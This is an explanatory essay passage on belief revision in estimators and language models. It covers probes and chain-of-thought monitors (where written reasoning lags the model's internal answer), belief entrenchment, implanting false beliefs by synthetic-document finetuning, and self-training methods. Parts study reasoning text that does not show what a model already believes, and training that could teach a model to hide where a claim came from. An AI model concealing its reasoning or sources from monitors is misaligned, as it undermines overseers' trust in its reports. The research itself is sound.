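Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, have tried to describe how an estimate should respond to a particular argument. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) defines a heuristic estimator as a procedure that estimates a mathematical quantity from a list of arguments about it. A new argument may change the estimate immediately, whereas a logical inductor may need a very long time to learn a pattern.

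The presumption of independence means treating quantities as unrelated until an argument shows a connection. The rule of thumb for 8,051 relied on this presumption to put the share of multiples of 83 among the remaining numbers at one in 83. A heuristic estimator would start with that figure and revise it when given an actual count as a further argument.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* lists six properties that a good estimator should have. For example, the estimate of a sum should equal the sum of the estimates. If there is a proof that a quantity is at least 0, there should be a corresponding argument that keeps the estimate from falling below 0, no matter what other arguments one adds. Irrelevant arguments should not change the estimate. In 2022 the researchers knew of no estimator with all six properties.

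*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds a version of the martingale property. Suppose the quantity is the sum of twenty decimal digits that the estimator can't predict. The average digit is 4.5, so the estimate is 90. An argument that calculates the first digit and finds a 5 raises it to 90.5. Another argument will calculate the second digit. Given only the first argument, the estimator should expect its estimate after both to be 90.5 as well. If G(Y | Π) is the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and Π′ is part of that set, the condition is

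G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

A stronger condition, error orthogonality, requires that the estimator predict no correlation between its errors and estimates based on some of the same arguments. If it predicted that its estimates would be too low whenever another estimate was high, for example, it could use the other estimate to correct them. A logical inductor approaches this kind of self-consistency over time, while a heuristic estimator would need it from the first argument on.

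## Language models that change their answer while reasoning

A logical inductor's credences are its prices, so anyone can look them up. A language model has no list of credences, so researchers have to decide where in the model a belief would be before they can tell whether that belief has changed.

### Four places to look

Suppose someone asks a model whether 8,051 is prime, and it writes out some divisions and answers "no". If its belief is in its weights, reasoning during the session can't change it, because the weights stay fixed. The belief could instead be in the activations, the numbers that the model computes from its weights and the text so far. These change with every new piece of text, so the belief could change before the model writes anything about it.

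The user can see the other two candidates for the model's belief, which are its chain of thought and its answer. If the belief is whatever the chain of thought expresses, the model is undecided for as long as it writes that it is still checking. If the belief is the answer, the model has no belief about 8,051 until it finishes, unless someone interrupts it and asks for an answer.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) recommend looking at a language model's activations to measure its beliefs. Researchers can't use bets to reveal a model's credences as they can with people, because the model can't collect its winnings. But they can read and alter every activation, which they can't do with the state of a human brain. The usual tool is a probe, a small separate program that learns to predict something from the activations, such as whether the sentence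 the model has just read is true.

A probe may pick up something other than belief, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the probe's readings are mostly true on questions that the model should be able to answer.
- Coherence: the readings roughly obey logic and probability, and stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence.
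- Uniformity: the same way of reading the activations works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the representation when it works out what to write.

None of these is enough alone. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes that told true sentences from false ones with over 80% accuracy on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had found a pattern that matched truth only in the original sentences. Coherence isn't enough to identify a belief either, because a model could also keep a coherent record of what most Westerners believe.

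To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers have to experiment on the model itself. They could shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and then ask it what to take out in the rain. If it stops recommending an umbrella, the representation was probably guiding its advice.

All four criteria concern a model's beliefs at a single moment. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how its beliefs should change over time, partly because researchers have no mature methods for measuring such changes. They suggest it may be reasonable to expect some stability within a session.

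### Whether coherence norms apply

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are language models rational?* that a language model that has learned only to predict text doesn't generally have beliefs, even if it represents the world. A belief is defective if it is false, but a state that serves to predict text is defective only if it predicts badly. A model that repeats an error common in its training text is therefore doing what it should. Further training that rewards truthful answers can give the model's internal states the aim of truth, and they may then be beliefs.

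Herrmann and Levinstein think the objection confuses a system's goal with its means. Natural selection favoured reproduction, yet people form accurate beliefs about many things. This dispute matters little for the main experiments below, because developers had given the models tested further training on human ratings or on problems with known answers.

Hofweber and colleagues also define a model's credence in a proposition p. One asks the model "Is it the case that p?" and adds up the probabilities of all the replies that assent, as(p), and of all those that dissent, ds(p). The credence is

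cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose a model is asked whether 8,051 is prime, and it gives a probability of 0.06 to "yes" and similar replies, 0.24 to "no" and similar replies, and 0.70 to replies such as "let me check". Under the definition, its credence that 8,051 is prime is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.24) = 0.2. This leaves out the most likely reply, which is to start reasoning. But one can track the model's credence as it reasons by asking again after it has written some of its working. The definition doesn't work for a model that lies, as Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge.

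They then argue that the credences of a model that aims at truth should obey the laws of probability. They measure error with the Brier score, the squared distance between credence and truth. If a model has a credence of 0.6 in both p and "not p", its total error is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, since exactly one of the two is true. With credences of 0.5 in each, the error would be 0.50. The incoherent credences are therefore less accurate in every possible world.

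For mathematics, this argument leads back to logical omniscience, which is too much to ask of a bounded agent.

Hofweber and colleagues don't extend Bayesian updating to current models because they see no clear sense in which a model has evidence. People get evidence by perceiving the world or learning from others, and a language model doesn't perceive. But reading a user's message or a search result seems close to learning from others, and either can contain information that the model's starting state did not determine. The martingale property doesn't require a notion of evidence, so it can apply to a model that reasons without new input.

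A model that gives contradictory answers may be reasoning badly, or it may be faithfully reproducing contradictions in its training text. Hofweber and colleagues propose to tell which by training new models on text whose coherence researchers control.

### Following an answer through the chain of thought

Many tests of belief revision supply new premises, so they measure how a model responds to new evidence. *DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) asks a model a logic question, then adds, removes or replaces one premise and asks again. On 30 problems, the small model Qwen3-1.7B got 67% right before the edit and 47% after. When the edit made a correct answer wrong, the model kept its old answer 60% of the time.

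In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) kept the question fixed and tracked the model's answer as it reasoned. They tested DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, and OpenAI's smaller GPT-OSS 120B on four-option multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks. MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 harder, graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

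The researchers tried to identify the model's eventual answer from the beginning of its chain of thought, and repeated this as the chain grew longer. They compared three methods:

- A probe read the activations so far. It had learned to predict which answer the model would finally give, whether or not that answer was correct.
- Forced answering cut off the reasoning and made the same model choose a letter immediately.
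- A monitor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text. It named the answer that the model seemed to have settled on, or replied "N/A" if the text did not show one.

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning "performative" because the model keeps writing steps that don't show how confident it already is. For R1 on GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started at low accuracy and improved together.

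To measure the gap, they divided each chain of thought into twenty parts. In each part, they compared how fast the accuracy of the probe, or of forced answering, was rising with how fast the monitor's accuracy was rising. The table gives the average difference between these rates. A value near 0 means that the text revealed the answer about as fast as the answer became available inside the model.

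| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The gap was about 35 times larger on the easier questions for R1 but only about twice as large for GPT-OSS, so the contrast between performative and genuine reasoning is much clearer for R1.

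The method may account for some of the gap. The monitor was instructed to reply "N/A" rather than guess too early, so it will lag whenever a model reviews all four options before choosing one. The researchers trained the probes only on MMLU, where they averaged 88% accuracy for R1. On GPQA-Diamond they averaged 68% for R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS, so they may miss some answers that are available early. But forced answering, which needs no training, shows the same contrast for R1.

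Smaller versions of R1 needed more of their reasoning to reach an answer. On MMLU, the probe could read the largest model's answer early in its reasoning. For a version with 1.5 billion weights, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half. One model can therefore recall the answer to a question that another has to work out.

### Changes of direction

Two of R1's answers show the difference between the kinds of reasoning. One was to a question about what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted the answer with over 90% confidence from the first step, and its confidence didn't change while the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times.

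The other question asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. The model first favoured the answer that would be correct in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38 the model's reasoning turned to how the two versions differ, and both its text and the probe switched to another answer. The model had received no new input since the question, and apparently had the information about this difference from the start.

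*Reasoning Theater* counts such inflection points, which include backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations. It classes a chain of thought as high-confidence if the probe put the final answer at 90% or above throughout. R1's MMLU answers had 0.020 inflection points per step in high-confidence chains and 0.045 in the others. The figures for GPT-OSS were 0.053 and 0.096. These are only about twofold differences, although the paper's abstract says inflection points occur "almost exclusively" in answers with large shifts in belief. Some of the difference may come from the questions, since a hard question can both make the model uncertain and lead to more inflection points in its text.

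Inflection points also don't reliably mark when a belief changes. Boppana and colleagues looked for steps where the probability the probe gave its leading answer jumped by at least 20 percentage points, and checked whether an inflection point followed within ten steps. For R1, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a jump as at other times on MMLU, but not on GPQA-Diamond. Results for GPT-OSS were also mixed, and the pattern changed with the window and threshold used. A user who reads "wait, let me reconsider" therefore can't tell from this whether the model's answer is about to change, has already changed or will stay the same.

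### What a decodable answer shows

A probe can predict a model's final answer from its activations even if the model has not settled on that answer yet. A pollster who knows a voter's age and town can often predict their vote before the voter has thought about the election. Similarly, a probe might detect that one option looks familiar to the model and predict that the model will choose it.

The probe might also compute part of its result itself rather than read it from the model. As a check, the researchers trained a probe on random labels, and it performed at about chance. But any probe trained on random labels should perform at chance on new questions, so the check can't measure how much the ordinary probe computes itself. A simpler probe that read one position at a time reached only 32%, which suggests that the information is spread over many positions.

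Forced answering is better evidence, because the model itself produces the answer. It resembles Kaplan and Schubert's test, in which an agent believes what its belief machine answers when asked. By that standard, R1 often believed its answer to an MMLU question before it wrote any reasoning. But the chess program also had a move ready at depth 2, and a deeper search changed it. A model's answer may likewise change after more thought.

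Once the probe was confident in an answer, further reasoning usually did little to improve accuracy. On MMLU, when the researchers stopped R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and took the probe's answer, they kept 97% of the original accuracy and cut the text by 68%. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% of the accuracy and cut the text by half.

Continuing at 90% confidence is still useful in the few cases where further checking changes the answer, as it did for the Python question. A model that checks an answer it already favours would produce a similar gap, so the gap need not reflect the pretence that "performative" suggests.

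The evidence doesn't fully meet Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for belief. The probe's success on both sets of questions is some evidence of uniformity, although it is less accurate on the harder set. But the probe reads off one of four letters, and the experiment doesn't test whether its readings stay coherent when someone rephrases or negates a question. The researchers also didn't alter the activations that the probe reads to see whether the model's answer changed, so they haven't shown that the model uses this information.

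### The Martingale Score

Even if a model's credence changes as it reasons, the change may follow its first impression instead of the quality of its arguments. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, try to detect this without knowing the right answers. Let b_prior be the credence before a piece of reasoning and Δb the change that follows. Over many questions, they fit the line

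Δb = β₁ × b_prior + β₀ + ε

where ε is the part of the change that the line doesn't explain. The Martingale Score is the slope, β₁. If credences have the martingale property, in the sense that the average change is 0 at every starting credence, the slope should be about 0. A positive slope means that high credences tend to rise relative to low ones. He and colleagues call this belief entrenchment, the tendency to update in favour of what one already thinks.

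The study tested six models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. The questions came from forecasting sites, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views, and acceptance decisions for papers at a machine-learning conference. Each model reasoned alone in a chain of thought or debated a copy of itself. It received either no special instructions, instructions to think critically, or instructions to argue only for its existing belief.

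The score was positive in 51 of the 54 chain-of-thought setups and statistically distinguishable from 0 in 48 of those. The average was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for the Reddit questions. These are scores for a single reasoning step, and the effect may build up over a whole chain. All three negative scores came from paper decisions by models instructed to argue only for their existing belief, even though those instructions should have raised the score. Debate on forecasting questions gave no score distinguishable from 0.

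All six models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. R1, the only one trained specifically to reason at length, showed significantly less entrenchment than the rest. He and colleagues say they have not studied such models systematically, so it is unclear how far the result applies to later reasoning models.

### Entrenchment or early underconfidence

A positive score can also come from good reasoning that starts from timid credences. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in each of a hundred claims, of which 90 are true, and a credence of 0.4 in another hundred, of which 10 are true. It then reasons perfectly, so every credence becomes 1 or 0. The average credence in the first hundred rises from 0.6 to 0.9, and the average in the others falls from 0.4 to 0.1. The slope is

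(0.3 − (−0.3)) / (0.6 − 0.4) = +3

At a credence of 0.6, this model assigned probability 0.6 to ending at 1 and 0.4 to ending at 0, so it had the martingale property under its own probabilities. An outsider could predict its changes only because its starting credences were too close to 0.5, not because it held on to its initial beliefs.

The table compares this model with three other invented ones. The last column gives the average squared error of each model's credences before and after reasoning.

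| Model | Starting credences | Share of claims true | Credences after reasoning | Score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident, reasons perfectly | 0.6 and 0.4 | 90% and 10% | 1 or 0, always correct | +3 | 0.18 → 0 |
| Well calibrated, entrenches | 0.6 and 0.4 | 60% and 40% | 0.9 and 0.1 | +3 | 0.24 → 0.33 |
| Well calibrated, reasons perfectly | 0.6 and 0.4 | 60% and 40% | 1 or 0, always correct | 0 | 0.24 → 0 |
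| Overconfident, reasons perfectly | 0.9 and 0.1 | 60% and 40% | 1 or 0, always correct | −0.75 | 0.33 → 0 |

The underconfident model and the entrenched model have the same score, although reasoning removes all of the underconfident model's error and increases the entrenched model's. He and colleagues measured scores much smaller than 3, but even slight underconfidence can produce a small score. If claims with a credence of 0.6 are true 61% of the time and claims with a credence of 0.4 are true 39% of the time, perfect reasoning gives a score of 0.1.

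On forecasting questions, setups with Martingale Scores further from 0 had worse Brier scores. In the chain-of-thought setups, a Martingale Score of 0 corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, the score a forecaster gets by always answering 0.5. A Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to a Brier score worse than 0.25. These results count against the explanation that high Martingale Scores come mainly from good reasoning that corrects overly cautious initial estimates, since one would then expect high scores to go with better forecasts.

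Still, the comparison is between setups that differ in model and instructions. An instruction to argue only one side could make forecasts worse and raise the score, even if neither effect caused the other. He and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but their claim to have demonstrated causality goes too far. They also found no link between the score and accuracy for the paper decisions, and the Reddit questions have no right answers to check.

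They also report that reasoning moved credences slightly closer to the truth on average. This does not clearly favour the innocent explanation, because they measured closeness by plain distance, which rewards exaggeration. In the table, the entrenched model's average distance from the truth falls from 0.48 to 0.42, but its Brier score gets worse. Comparing Brier scores before and after reasoning on the same questions would separate the two explanations better.

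It is also unclear whether these credences belong to the reasoning model or to the judge, GPT-4o, which assigned a credence at every step of each chain of thought. GPT-4o was told to give its own assessment as an independent observer, including its credence before the reasoning began. The score may therefore partly measure how GPT-4o responds to another model's arguments. Other judges, including two people, mostly agreed with GPT-4o, but they were doing the same task, so their agreement doesn't show whose credences were measured. GPT-4o also saw all the steps at once. If the conclusion influenced the starting credence it assigned, that alone could produce a positive slope, because starting credences would lean towards the final ones.

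Random errors in the starting credences would lower the slope rather than raise it, because a credence that the judge sets too high by accident will tend to fall at the next reading. The scores were positive despite this, so they probably reflect a real pattern. Entrenchment is the more likely explanation for the forecasting questions, but for the other two kinds of question the evidence isn't enough to tell entrenchment from underconfidence.

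### Beliefs that researchers implant

Researchers can also train a model to accept a false claim, then see whether it reasons its way out of believing it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 claims in *Believe It or Not*, mostly using Llama 3.3 70B. One claim was that cakes normally bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F.

Their most successful method was synthetic document finetuning. They had another language model write 40,000 documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true, then trained the model on these together with ordinary web text. They compared this with putting a persuasive case for the claim in the prompt and with editing the stored fact directly in the weights.

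Direct editing did poorly throughout. Prompting and document training both led the model to use the claim in related tasks. For example, it might use the wrong temperature when asked to write software for an oven. The two methods had different results when the researchers told the model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. The prompted model largely abandoned the claim, while the model trained on documents usually kept it. The document-trained model also usually kept the claim through four rounds of debate with a model that pointed out contradictions. Acting on a claim is therefore weaker evidence of belief than still holding it after scrutiny.

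Warning a model about false training gives it new information. To better isolate the effect of reasoning, Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B and had it think for up to 30 steps before answering. They report that the implanted beliefs were robust to the extra thinking.

More reasoning can expose a false belief only if the belief conflicts with something else the model accepts. The documents describe a detailed world in which the claim is true, so they supply supporting facts as well as the claim. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were less stable. A model that had learned that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, rather than the square, used the cube when solving physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to find the mistake in a text that stated it. Elga and Rayo could describe the two tasks as two rows of an access table. The model had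 the information it needed to correct its physics but didn't apply it when solving the problems.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to produce equally deep beliefs without training a new model for each claim. They trained a model on documents about thousands of false claims, each with its claim in a marked field of the prompt. They then put a new false claim in the field and measured how often the model acted on it without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, this rate rose from 9% for the original Qwen3-8B to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. The resulting beliefs were less stable than those from separate training, and the models gave them up more often when a user said that authoritative sources disagreed. The experiments used only small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

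Sutradhar and Roger translated activations from the middle of the model into words and counted terms such as "false" and "mistaken". In the original model, these terms came up much more often when the prompt contained a false claim than when it contained a true one. In the trained model, they were about as rare for false claims as for true ones, which suggests that the model wasn't internally treating what it wrote as false.

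They then rewarded the model for acting on the claim without citing the prompt in either its reasoning or its answer. This made it more resistant to users who disagreed. But the reward was almost the same as their measure of belief, which they warn makes the measure harder to trust. A model could earn the reward by coming to accept the claim or by learning not to say where the claim came from.

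## Systems that improve by training on their own outputs

The researchers who implanted false beliefs in language models chose the training text. In self-training, the system produces its own training material, so it is less obvious how the system could become more accurate. An early success was AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that learned board games by playing against itself.

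### AlphaZero

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained separate copies of AlphaZero for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Each copy started with random weights and the rules of its game, and trained without human games.

AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and returns a probability p for each move, along with a value v, which estimates the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move, the program searches possible continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and moves that it has rarely tried. Let π be the share of the search that goes to each move. Because the search looks ahead, π is usually a better guide than p. Training moves p towards π, and v towards the game's final result z, by reducing the loss

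l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over the moves, θ stands for the weights, and the last term discourages large weights.

In the earlier chess position, where capturing a pawn allows checkmate, the network might at first favour the capture, but the search would find the mate.

| Move | Network's probability | Share of the search | Probability after one small update |
|---|---|---|---|
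| Take the pawn | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.487 |
| Move the h-pawn | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.314 |
| Anything else | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.199 |

Suppose that v is 0.1 and the program goes on to win, so z is 1. Without the last term, the loss is 0.9² + 1.14 = 1.95. The network computes its probabilities from a score for each option, and the loss falls fastest if the scores change in proportion to π − p, which is −0.3, +0.4 and −0.1. A step of one tenth of that size gives the last column. The same step raises v by 0.1 × 2 × 0.9 = 0.18, to 0.28, and the loss falls to 1.64. (A real update changes the weights, which affect every position, and averages over 4,096 positions at a time.)

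After many such updates, the network rejects the capture without any search. The next search starts from a better guess and can concentrate on more promising moves, which gives the network better targets.

AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating its training games. The fully trained version lost no games in a 100-game match against Stockfish, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

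AlphaZero's only information about chess came from the rules, which determined the legal moves and the winner of each game. Finzi and colleagues use AlphaZero to show that classical measures of information describe such learning poorly. One such measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. The rules and the training algorithm are short, so by this measure the trained network's weights hold little information beyond the random choices made during training. But the only known way to get from the rules to those weights takes an enormous amount of computation.

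### Majority votes as rewards

A chess program can use the rules to determine who won, but a language model often has no comparable way to check whether an answer is right. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's own majority vote instead. For each question, the model writes 64 answers. The most common one becomes the label, and training rewards answers that match it. The researchers trained models on benchmark questions without the correct answers, then tested them on the same questions.

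The table shows the average accuracy of single answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-weight mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba. AIME, AMC and MATH-500 are sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| AMC | 35.6% | 68.1% |
| MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 29.1% | 27.7% |

This worked on AIME even though the majority answer, which served as the label, was at first right only 37% of the time. Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the rewards were still correct. The wrong answers were so scattered that, even when the label was wrong, most of them differed from it and correctly received no reward.

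But this doesn't fully explain the improvement. Suppose the right answer to a question is 12, and ten attempts give 30 twice, 12 once and seven other numbers once each. The vote picks 30. Seven of the ten rewards are correct, but training rewards only 30, which is wrong, so it makes 30 more likely and 12 less likely.

A better explanation may be that the model was underconfident. Its most common answer made up only 16.6% of its attempts on AIME but was right 37% of the time. Always giving that answer would have scored about 37%, which could account for most of the rise to 40.2%. This doesn't explain all of the gain on AMC, where the average accuracy of a smaller model, with 1.5 billion weights, was more than 20 points higher after training than that of its original 16-answer majority vote. Training can surpass the original vote because the model votes again as it improves, which produces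 better labels, and because what it learns from one question can help with others.

Some of the gain may also come from learning to finish an answer. On the easiest problems in MATH-500, the untrained smaller model wrote an average of 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072, and got 25.9% right. It got 36.3% right on problems of medium difficulty, which suggests that mathematical ability was not the only obstacle. After training, its answers to the easiest problems averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were right. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose by only 17 points, to 39.2%.

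### When agreement grows around a wrong answer

Suppose a model wrongly says that 8,051 is prime in 60% of its attempts. A majority vote among 64 attempts will pick "prime" about 93% of the time. If "prime" wins each vote and each round of training doubles its odds, its share of attempts rises from 60% to 75%, 86% and 92%. The model becomes more confident while its accuracy on this question falls from 40% to 8%.

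*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle, in which a popular false answer gains a larger share of the vote each round. An outside check can break the cycle. In this case, the result of a program that divides 8,051 by 83 would override the vote.

Taking more votes would make the problem worse. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish errors caused by sampling too few answers from errors that remain because the model's most common answer is wrong. They conclude that one generally can't identify the second kind without outside supervision, so their method only makes training more cautious when the vote could easily have gone the other way. It matched or beat the best earlier method in 24 of 30 comparisons. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) likewise proposes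 rewarding only answers with a strong consensus. Neither approach would help much with 8,051 once 92% of the attempts wrongly agreed on "prime".

Majority voting produces the pattern that the Martingale Score detects, because anyone who sees the first vote can usually predict which way the model's confidence will move. The change is an improvement only if the model's favourite answers are right more often than their share of the vote suggests, as they were on AIME. On GPQA-Diamond, the untrained model's accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so its votes provided little useful information for training. The 1.4-point drop in accuracy there is consistent with this explanation, but small enough to be chance.

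### Tasks that a model sets itself

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, replaced the vote with a computer that runs code. One language model both invents programming tasks and solves them. Each task uses a program, an input and the resulting output. With a program that multiplies two whole numbers greater than 1, for example, the model might have to

- predict the output for the inputs 83 and 97 (deduction);
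- find inputs that give 8,051 (abduction);
- write the program, given some examples of inputs and outputs and a short description (induction).

A Python interpreter runs each proposed program twice to check that it works and gives the same output both times. It later checks the solution. Any inputs that give the right output are accepted, so 97 and 83 would also be correct.

As a solver, the model receives a reward when its solution is correct. As an inventor of tasks, it receives 1 minus the solver's success rate, or nothing if the solver always or never succeeds. For example, a task solved in two of eight attempts gives the inventor a reward of 0.75. This favours tasks that the model solves only occasionally, though a hard task may teach it nothing useful.

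The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model specialised in programming, improved from an average of 40.2 to 50.4 on outside tests of code and mathematics. That was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems people had selected. Most of the gain came in mathematics, where the average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although all the training tasks were about code. A model with 3 billion weights gained 5.7 points, and one with 14 billion gained 13.2.

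The results were weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from 16.0 to 19.2, compared with 20.5 when it was trained on human-selected mathematics problems. It also occasionally produced reasoning that alarmed the researchers, who therefore called for work on safer training.

"Absolute zero" refers only to the data for this stage of training. The models had already learned from large amounts of human text and code, and people had chosen the kinds of task. Python also reliably determined what each program does. Like the outside calculator, it supplied results that already followed from the rules but that the model often got wrong on its own.

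### Sharpening

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) explain how a model could improve without any outside check. They start from the observation that models are often better at recognising a good answer than at producing one, just as the factors of 8,051 are easier to check than to find. They use "sharpening" for any process that makes a model more likely to give the answers it already rates highly. On this account, self-training only makes the information a model already has easier to reach.

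The simplest rating is the model's probability for a whole response. Generating text by picking the likeliest word at each step can miss the response with the highest probability. Suppose a model starts its response with "A" with probability 0.6 and with "B" with probability 0.4. After "A" it is equally likely to continue in either of two ways, while after "B" there is only one way to continue. This method then produces a response with probability 0.3, although the response that starts with "B" has probability 0.4. If training raises the probability of the "B" response above 0.5, the method is certain to find it.

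To sharpen a model, one can draw many responses to each question, keep the most probable one, and train the model on the responses kept. This works only if the sample includes the model's most probable response. If that response has probability 0.02, it appears once in 50 draws on average. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the average, across questions, of 1 divided by this probability. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can sometimes avoid needing this many samples.

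In tests with 50 responses per question, the method improved the accuracy of Phi3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, by 19% on competition mathematics and about 2% on elementary-school problems, relative to its ordinary answers. These figures come from the best point in each training run, so they may somewhat overstate the gains.

The definition of sharpening does not require correct answers, so a perfectly sharpened model could be wrong every time. In experiments without any training, choosing the most probable response from a larger set sometimes lowered accuracy. One cause was unreliable ratings from weak models. Another was that short responses tend to have higher probabilities, so this method favoured answers with too little reasoning.

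The methods differ in where the problems come from and what judges the answers. The table also includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which people supply problems with known answers or tests.

| Method | Source of problems | Judge of answers | Can the judge correct a popular mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Its own games | The rules of the game | Yes, if search or play exposes it |
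| Absolute Zero | The model | Python | Yes |
| TTRL | People | The model's majority vote | No |
| Sharpening by probability | People | The model's own probabilities | No |
| RLVR | People | Known answers or tests | Yes |

Even when only the model evaluates its outputs, the choice of problems gives it some information, because a competition question has a definite answer that a student could find.

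### New ability or greater reliability

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives models new reasoning abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@256 gives an idea of which problems the model can solve at all.

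During one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. In mathematics, code and problems with images, trained models did better with one attempt, but untrained models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an untrained model with 32 billion weights scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

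An example with two problems shows how both results can occur. Before training, a model solves one problem in 10% of its attempts and the other in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

The untrained models' success seems to come from sound reasoning rather than lucky guesses. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest elementary-school problems each model had solved. The reasoning was sound for 24 of 25 problems with the untrained model and 23 of 25 with the trained one. They also found that the untrained model was likely to write the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, training on a stronger model's written reasoning widened the range of problems a model could solve.

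*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, one of several replies that appeared in 2026, tracks individual problems and finds that during training some go from unsolved to solved within 256 attempts, while others go the opposite way. The total number solved can therefore fall even when the model has learned to solve new problems. Restricting the updates to problems with the lowest success rates raised pass@256 above that of the untrained model on difficult benchmarks.

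*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training builds new chains of reasoning from steps the model can already do. Suppose a problem has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts, and has only a 22% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model solves the problem in about 60% of attempts. Training has only made each step more reliable, but the model now regularly solves a problem that it would usually have failed to solve in 256 attempts.

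Two papers from November 2026 examined models' internal representations. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* reports that training changes a model's outputs but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* also finds that internal representations stay largely the same, and that models therefore improve mostly on easy problems. Training on hard problems can still extend the range of problems that models solve, but it also makes them forget how to solve some easy ones. When they forget little, as on tests unlike the training problems, pass@k can rise. This would explain much of the conflict between the earlier results. Unchanged representations don't rule out new abilities, because a model could combine the same representations in new ways.

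The evidence suggests that RLVR mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, with some real gains on problems at the edge of what a model can do. How much of this counts as new depends on how many attempts one allows. AlphaZero started by playing random moves, so it had some chance of playing any legal game. With 30 legal moves at each turn, it would play a given sequence of 40 moves about once in 10^59 games. In that sense the untrained AlphaZero could already play every brilliant game, but nobody would say it had the ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge the same point about language models, so they count only what a model can do in up to about a thousand attempts. This limit is reasonable, but a solution that appears once in a thousand attempts may be useless to a user who asks only once.

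### Belief, skill or starting credence

When a system improves through self-training, the change could be in a belief, a skill or the credences with which it will start on future questions. These changes can occur together, but each has its own test:

- **Belief.** Ask a question from the training set before and after training, with no time to reason. If the immediate answer changes, and stays the same when someone rephrases the question, the system has probably changed a belief.
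- **Skill.** Give the system new problems of the same kind, with the same computing budget before and after. If it solves more of them, its skill has improved.
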